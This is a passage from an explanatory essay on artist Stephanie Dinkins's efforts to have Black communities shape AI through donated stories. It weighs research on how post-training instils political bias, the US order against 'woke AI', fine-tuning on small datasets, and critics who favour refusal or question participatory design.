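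In a follow-up, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tried to find the stage at which political leanings appear. If the leanings come from the original training text, a base model should already have them before post-training, the tuning that turns it into a chatbot. They compared base and chat versions of seven small models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They wrote short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked the opposite question, to rule out a preference for whichever name or answer came first.

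The measure was the log-odds, log P(A) − log P(B), where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities the model gives to countries A and B as the answer. Zero means no preference. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the log-odds in favor of China rose from −0.15 as a base model, close to even, to +2.91 as a chatbot, or about 18 to 1. It even preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland. Telling it to be neutral reduced the preference but didn't remove it. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple instructions like this did little to stop models from favoring particular countries' versions of history.

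In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect from its maker's home. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which moved slightly against China. The count alone is weak evidence, because if each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that lopsided would turn up one time in eight. A test that also counts the size of each shift gives stronger support. Still, Qwen was the only Chinese model that clearly favored China after post-training, and even its preference shrank when it could explain its reasoning before answering. Its choices then split almost evenly, and the underlying odds fell to about 2.3 to 1.

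"It's the humans, not the data" is too strong a summary, because post-training also uses data, such as example answers and people's ratings of answers, though makers commission or select this data for a purpose. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether any company wanted its model to favor a country or whether this was a side effect of training it to be helpful or cautious. They also acknowledge that the base models may have had leanings that the questions didn't reveal.

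The evidence that employers' priorities shape AI systems is stronger than the evidence that engineers' demographics do. Face-analysis companies quickly improved their systems after public criticism, and American language models differ from one another although their makers recruit from much the same pool. The one experiment that compared engineers directly found that their sex and race made no detectable difference to how biased their programs were. Dinkins's complaint about profit is therefore better supported than her complaint about homogeneous programmers, though none of this research separates profit from a company's other aims. As with COMPAS, the decisions that matter most are about what to predict, test and reward, and an engineer of any background may have little say in them. Having more Black people among those who make these decisions might change more, but none of these studies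 tested that.

### The order against "woke AI"

Some people who would agree with Dinkins about little else also think that makers' values get into AI. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts what models produce. One of its examples is an image generator, evidently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on writing the principles into contracts. The order covers only government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else.

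The order and Dinkins both assume that a company's choices shape its model's output. They differ on which values are harmful and whether a model can be free of values. Dinkins says AI is not neutral. De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", since a model's output always emphasizes some things over others. He compares AI to journalism, where democracies protect a free press instead of enforcing neutral reporting, and he would rather regulators prevent monopolies than police models' output. Buyl and colleagues add that rules requiring neutrality are open to political abuse, because whoever enforces them decides what counts as neutral.

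The order also says developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments in a model's answers. This would cover a deliberate correction like Google's, if the correction counted as partisan, but not an image generator that draws almost everyone white because nobody thought to check. Dinkins objects mostly to oversights of this kind.

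## Why does she want Black communities to shape AI rather than refuse it?

Dinkins agrees with much of what people say when they refuse AI. In her interview with Scientific American, she brought up the complaint that companies are taking people's data and exploiting them, and granted that they are. She still wants Black communities to contribute. She gives her reasons piecemeal, over several interviews, but they fit together roughly like this:

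- Companies will build these systems anyway. In the FAQ for her 2025 project in Brooklyn, Dinkins writes that it is happening "with or without us".
- If communities contribute nothing, the systems will describe them all the same, probably in terms that outsiders chose.
- Criticism won't fix this by itself. Dinkins told the Rockefeller Foundation that she understands holding makers' feet to the fire, but doesn't want protest to drag people away from the chance to change AI.
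- Communities know things that everyone else needs. "My family knows things that this nation needs to know", she said at a panel in Brooklyn in September 2025, which More Art's *Who Tells the Future?* (2025) transcribes.

She also thinks that going without AI will leave people of color "way behind in the long run". She told Beyond Noise that people of color often tell her AI wasn't made for them. She answers that plenty of things weren't, and people made those things their own.

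The point about criticism is the weakest of these. Public criticism led the face-analysis companies to improve their products quickly, and Dinkins herself told Leeman that people who lobbied against biased systems had changed them "in a lot of ways". Criticism works when outsiders can see and measure the fault, but less well when nobody outside a community knows what is missing, so her case depends heavily on the claim about knowledge.

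Her favorite example of such knowledge is her grandmother's garden. The family lived in Tottenville, on Staten Island, in one of the few places in town that would rent to Black families. In Mitra's book, Dinkins describes how her grandmother planted the garden in a dirt lot beside the building. Neighbors, including white neighbors who had been hostile, stopped to admire it and eventually talked to her, and Black families there became safer as a result. This is knowledge about how to live among people who don't want you, and few strangers would have written it down. It is unclear whether an AI system could do anything useful with it. Dinkins told the Brooklyn audience that she doesn't know if her plan will work but is willing to give it some time.

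### Afro-now-ism

Dinkins was urging people to act well before 2020, but she named this attitude that June in *Afro-now-ism*, an essay for the magazine Noema. Writing during the pandemic and the protests against racism, she argued that Black people should stop waiting for a promised land that may not arrive in their lifetimes. She defines Afro-now-ism as "a willful practice that imagines the world as one needs it to be", and the practice is meant to start today. The name plays on Afrofuturism, the tradition of imagining Black life in speculative futures. Dinkins had noticed, as she discussed with Leeman, that the art establishment tends to recognize Black artists for work about history or the future, and she wanted room for work about the present.

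In the essay, Dinkins acknowledges that oppression doesn't disappear when someone stops thinking about it. She recommends working out which obstacles are hard, which are soft and which a person can sometimes ignore. She wants people to ask what they would like to create as well as which injustices they are fighting. For AI, this means ordinary people should help decide what the technology is for, instead of leaving that to others and objecting afterward.

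This is an incomplete argument against refusal, because somebody who campaigns to ban a technology is also acting now. In the essay, Dinkins even allows for a kind of withdrawal, writing that communities sometimes need time to build and grow "apart from the whole", provided they find ways back to understanding. She objects to waiting and to the habit of spending all one's energy on opposition.

### Not the Only One

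Her first long attempt at making AI differently was *Not the Only One*, which she began in 2018. It is a glass sculpture with three faces that talks to visitors, speaking as "I" on behalf of three women in her family. Dinkins is one of the three, and she recorded interviews with the other two: her aunt, who was born in the South in 1932 and worked in the same factory for forty years, and her niece, who was born in 1997. In a talk titled *Not The Only One*, Dinkins (2019) presented the project as an experiment with small, community-focused data.

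The interviews worked well as family history. Dinkins had long wondered how her great-grandfather came to own land in Georgia, which nobody had ever explained. She told Leeman that the formality of a recorded interview got people talking, and that her aunt opened up to Dinkins's niece in different ways than to Dinkins herself. Some of what they shared was private. Dinkins told Rasheed that the artwork's dataset includes things her relatives had never wanted to say, and she talked about hiding information in plain sight. This is risky because a system that learns from a secret may repeat it to a visitor.

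Three women's interviews are far too little text to teach a machine English, so Dinkins also needed a base dataset. She found it hard to get one that "didn't feel violent". By violence she means stereotyping and labeling. A collection of film dialogue, for instance, would be full of Black servants and supportive friends who are rarely the main characters, and a system that learned English from it might tell her aunt's life in the voice of a minor character. She eventually made her own base dataset, which added about 40,000 lines to the interviews.

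That is very little by the standards of machine learning, and Dinkins told Scientific American that the result is "very wonky". It sometimes answers correctly and sometimes produces complete non sequiturs. Visitors get angry with it or try tricks that work on other chatbots but fail here. Dinkins says she prefers this to setting her family's history on top of "historic cruelty". She has also come to like the faults, because a machine that doesn't serve people on demand may make them wonder why they expected it to.

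The trade is defensible for an artwork, but it makes the piece hard to use as evidence. If gentler base data produced a better account of Black family life, the non sequiturs would hide it. Dinkins is also less strict about what the system learns later. It keeps learning from visitors, some of whom may say vile things, and she told Rasheed that she wouldn't remove those remarks because they reflect the society around it. This seems inconsistent with the trouble she took to keep the same society out of the base data.

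### Collecting strangers' stories

Dinkins next used her 2021 app, *Binary Calculations Are Inadequate to Assess Us*, to invite people to donate pictures and texts that honored their lives and cultures. At its first exhibition, visitors used it on iPads in voting booths. Mitra says the app produced one collection of images and one of text, for anyone to use in place of existing datasets.

Its successor is *The Stories We Tell Our Machines*, an app that asks people about their dreams, memories, culture, hopes and fears. In the summer and fall of 2025 it was the center of *If We Don't, Who Will?*, the shipping container in downtown Brooklyn. Passers-by could type a story, record one or talk to an artist inside, and a customized image generator turned the stories into pictures on the container's screens. Stony Brook University reports that the app works in several languages, including Swahili,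 Tagalog and Amharic. ChatGPT produced the first translations and native speakers refined them.

Dinkins has relaxed her rule about base data. She built the base data for her sculpture *Not the Only One* line by line, but for the Brooklyn stories she used an open-source image model that was trained on strangers' pictures and had the white default she complains about. The resulting pictures are far more fluent than the sculpture's conversation, partly because she accepted base data she didn't choose.

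The companion exhibition, *Data Trust*, ran from September 19, 2025 to March 22, 2026, according to ICA San José's *Data Trust FAQ* (2026). Dinkins and scientists she worked with also encoded local Black and brown residents' stories in DNA. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, so text can be converted into a sequence of those units and back. The DNA went into bacteria that live in the soil alongside okra and California black oaks. Dinkins wants the land to hold the stories even if the building disappears, because Black Americans have a claim to that land that the country has been slow to recognize. Decoding has so far returned mangled text that she calls "a weird poem". Genevieve Quick complained in her 48 Hills review, *‘Data Trust’ envisions a technology of equity*, that the exhibition explained very little of the science, so visitors had to trust the artist about parts they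 couldn't see.

In the Brooklyn FAQ, Dinkins asks people to share only what they are comfortable releasing. She promises to shuffle the stories and remove identifying details before they enter the system. The stories then go into a data commons used to help train experimental, noncommercial models.

These promises are in tension with what she wants the stories to do. A story about one family's land in one Georgia county can identify the family without naming anybody, but removing the county loses some of the detail she is collecting. She told Scientific American she wants a dataset that others can distribute widely and use to train their systems, without "denaturing" the stories. But once thousands of people have copies, a ban on commercial use is hard to enforce, and a contributor who changes her mind can't withdraw her story from those copies.

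For now, these problems concern a planned dataset. In October 2025 Dinkins was starting to turn the stories into an open dataset with computer scientists and art students at Stony Brook, and in March 2026 she still described it as the next step. There is no sign of a public release since then, and her own installations are the only systems known to have used the stories.

### Could a small collection change a large model?

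Adding such a collection to a large model's other training data would achieve almost nothing. If the 40,000 lines behind *Not the Only One* average ten words each, and a model trains on ten trillion words, those lines would make up one word in 25 million.

Fine-tuning is more promising. Here somebody takes a finished model and continues training it on a small, specific collection. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the model's original numbers alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of numbers, the corrected table is

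W + (α/r) × BA

where B and A are two thin tables, r is their width and α controls the size of the correction. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, W holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. *Advancing Equitable AI* (2025) used LoRA with that width to tune a seven-billion-parameter model on people's answers to only 54 questions about Latin America. A shipping container could collect that much in a week, though a model that can take in 54 answers won't necessarily learn much from them.

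Better evidence comes from India. *IKS-Instruct* (2026) describes 24,000 examples for teaching models about traditional Indian learning. Before tuning, a model wrote fluently about India but scored near zero on accurately demonstrating the techniques it was asked about. Tuned versions scored between 6.1 and 6.4, including one trained on just 13,882 examples. The comparison is rough, because the near-zero score comes from an earlier, smaller pilot and other language models did the grading. Still, a collection this size seems able to teach a model specific things it didn't know.

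*The Culture Funnel* (2026) reports more discouraging results from further tuning an existing model on 474,800 culture-related examples taken from a general training set. The model's score rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms, but fell by 0.8 on everyday cultural knowledge and by 5 on a math test. Tuning on small collections carries a known risk that a model will get slightly better at one thing and forget another. But software selected these examples by tag from existing material, whereas Dinkins asks people to write new ones that supply what the model lacks.

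The results also depend on the model. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) tuned three families of models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese data and found no single dataset property that predicted improvement in every case. A dataset of Brooklyn stories might improve one company's model but not another's.

Even a successful test might not satisfy Dinkins. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tunes models toward the five groups they represent worst and checks whether the other 58 become less well represented. But its training target for each question is the most common answer within the group. A model could learn those answers perfectly and still fail to represent people whose answers are unusual, such as the grandmother with the garden. Dinkins wants models to reflect the variety within a community, and also wants something she calls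 care, which has no standard test.

The larger obstacle is that somebody has to choose to use the data. Idris Brewster, an artist who spoke on the Brooklyn panel, had recently proposed a dataset for a small language model at a meeting in Paris. People there told him the dataset wouldn't help large models and that he should change the project if he wanted funding.

### "Do they deserve to know?"

Brewster runs the Kinfolk Foundation, which makes an augmented-reality archive of Black and brown history. He used to work for Google and isn't hostile to technology, so his doubts about Dinkins's plan are worth taking seriously. When she spoke of gifting stories to AI, he asked whether "they" deserve to know, since the exchange often benefits only one side. At the Paris meeting, he had mentioned that he was working with the Baldwin family's data. The researchers were visibly excited, and he decided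 he couldn't give them the data.

Dinkins said she constantly changes her mind about whether people should give their stories to AI or not do it at all. "I don't think they deserve it, but I think I deserve it", she conceded. She has to live in the society that AI systems are helping to run, and she wants it to recognize her. She said she could leave, but she has tried living in other countries and always ends up back in the United States.

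Her answer is a good reason to want better AI but a weaker reason to hand over data, because deserving a decent system doesn't mean that donating data will produce one. Around the same time, she told Leeman that the system "doesn't deserve our data unless it can care for it correctly", which makes the gift more like a bargain. But she doesn't say who would judge whether a company had kept its side of the bargain, or what contributors could do if it hadn't.

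Olivia McKayla Ross, another panelist, would rather rely less on bargaining and more on secrecy. She has taught a class called Advanced Secret Keeping, partly because she dreads what happens to people who can't keep secrets from the dominant culture. She likes encryption because it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

The programmer and organizer Nabil Hassein made a firmer case for refusal years earlier. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) accepts that the software often fails on Black faces and asks who would gain if it didn't. He notes that half of American adults were already in a police face-recognition database, and that Baltimore's police had used the technology to identify people in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. More accurate software would make such identification easier. He would rather forbid the police to use face recognition, and he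 suggests that being hard to recognize may give Black people a temporary advantage.

Being missed by a facial recognition system may protect someone, but it would be a risky advantage. The system can also make a false match, which can get an innocent person arrested, and false matches have been more common for some African and Asian faces. The ban Hassein demands would deal with both errors, so his argument doesn't depend on the benefit of being missed.

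Inclusion can also do harm before anyone builds an AI system. The AI Now Institute reports that people collecting face scans approached Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta and paid them with $5 Starbucks gift cards. It connects this to "predatory inclusion", the scholar Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for programs that bring marginalized people in and leave them worse off.

Dinkins shares some of this worry. She told Rasheed that she thinks about surveillance "all the time", because communities of color already get too much of it, and she wrote in her piece for the Rockefeller Foundation that engaging with AI doesn't mean giving up the fight against a direct threat. Under that view, someone could refuse police face recognition and still contribute to a storytelling system. Hassein's position is also closer to hers than his title suggests. He wants Black communities to design and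 run new technologies for their own benefit, and *Not the Only One* is roughly an example of that. They would probably disagree about the open dataset, since anyone could use it, including the companies and agencies he wants to keep out.

### Taking part without power

Other critics accept participation in principle but think it usually treats participants unfairly. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out that millions of people already take part in AI without being asked, for example by solving the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. They call this work and say that AI makers should ask for consent, let people opt out and offer pay. They also describe consultation, in which experts hold a workshop and may then ignore its results. A third kind of participation is a long partnership aimed at justice, which they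 consider very difficult inside a company that wants to sell the same product everywhere. They use the term "participation-washing" for presenting unpaid work or a workshop with no influence as a partnership.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, give earlier examples of participation that left power where it was. British colonial governments ruled through local chiefs, which made their power look like participation. American companies in the 1970s and 1980s invited office workers to help design products, and got better products without giving the workers any more control. A French poster from May 1968 conjugates "participate" as "I participate, you participate" and so on, but ends with "they profit". Birhane and colleagues still want participation to grow, but with more attention to who benefits from it.

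By these standards, Dinkins's projects do well on consent but less well on power. People in Brooklyn chose to contribute and got a picture and a conversation in return. The FAQ doesn't mention pay. It describes the commons as shared and community-made, but doesn't explain how contributors would vote on requests to use the data or turn them down. They would need some such procedure to bargain with a large company.

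Dinkins has experienced empty participation herself. She told the Brooklyn audience about expert meetings where she was supposed to be the Black person, the woman and the disabled person "all rolled into one". She said she can usually tell at once when the organizers are there to tick boxes, and that they tend to lose interest when she says something they don't like. At one meeting she asked some 30 leading mathematicians to imagine something and tell the room, and she was frightened by how hard they found it. She keeps going to these meetings because she feels it falls to her generation. She told Brewster and Ross that people their age shouldn't have to, but added that, "sadly", the voices do need to be in the room.

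By late 2025 she was also less confident that gains would last. She told Leeman that writers such as Ruha Benjamin and Meredith Broussard had helped bring about real changes, but that "now we're on a U-turn". She was talking mainly about the government and the political mood, and offered no measurements of AI systems getting worse. The order against "woke AI" a few months earlier fits her description, at least for government purchases.

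If Dinkins is right about the U-turn, it counts against relying on advice to companies, because a company that corrected its product under one kind of pressure can undo the correction under another. A dataset that a community holds itself would be harder to take away, but also easy to ignore.
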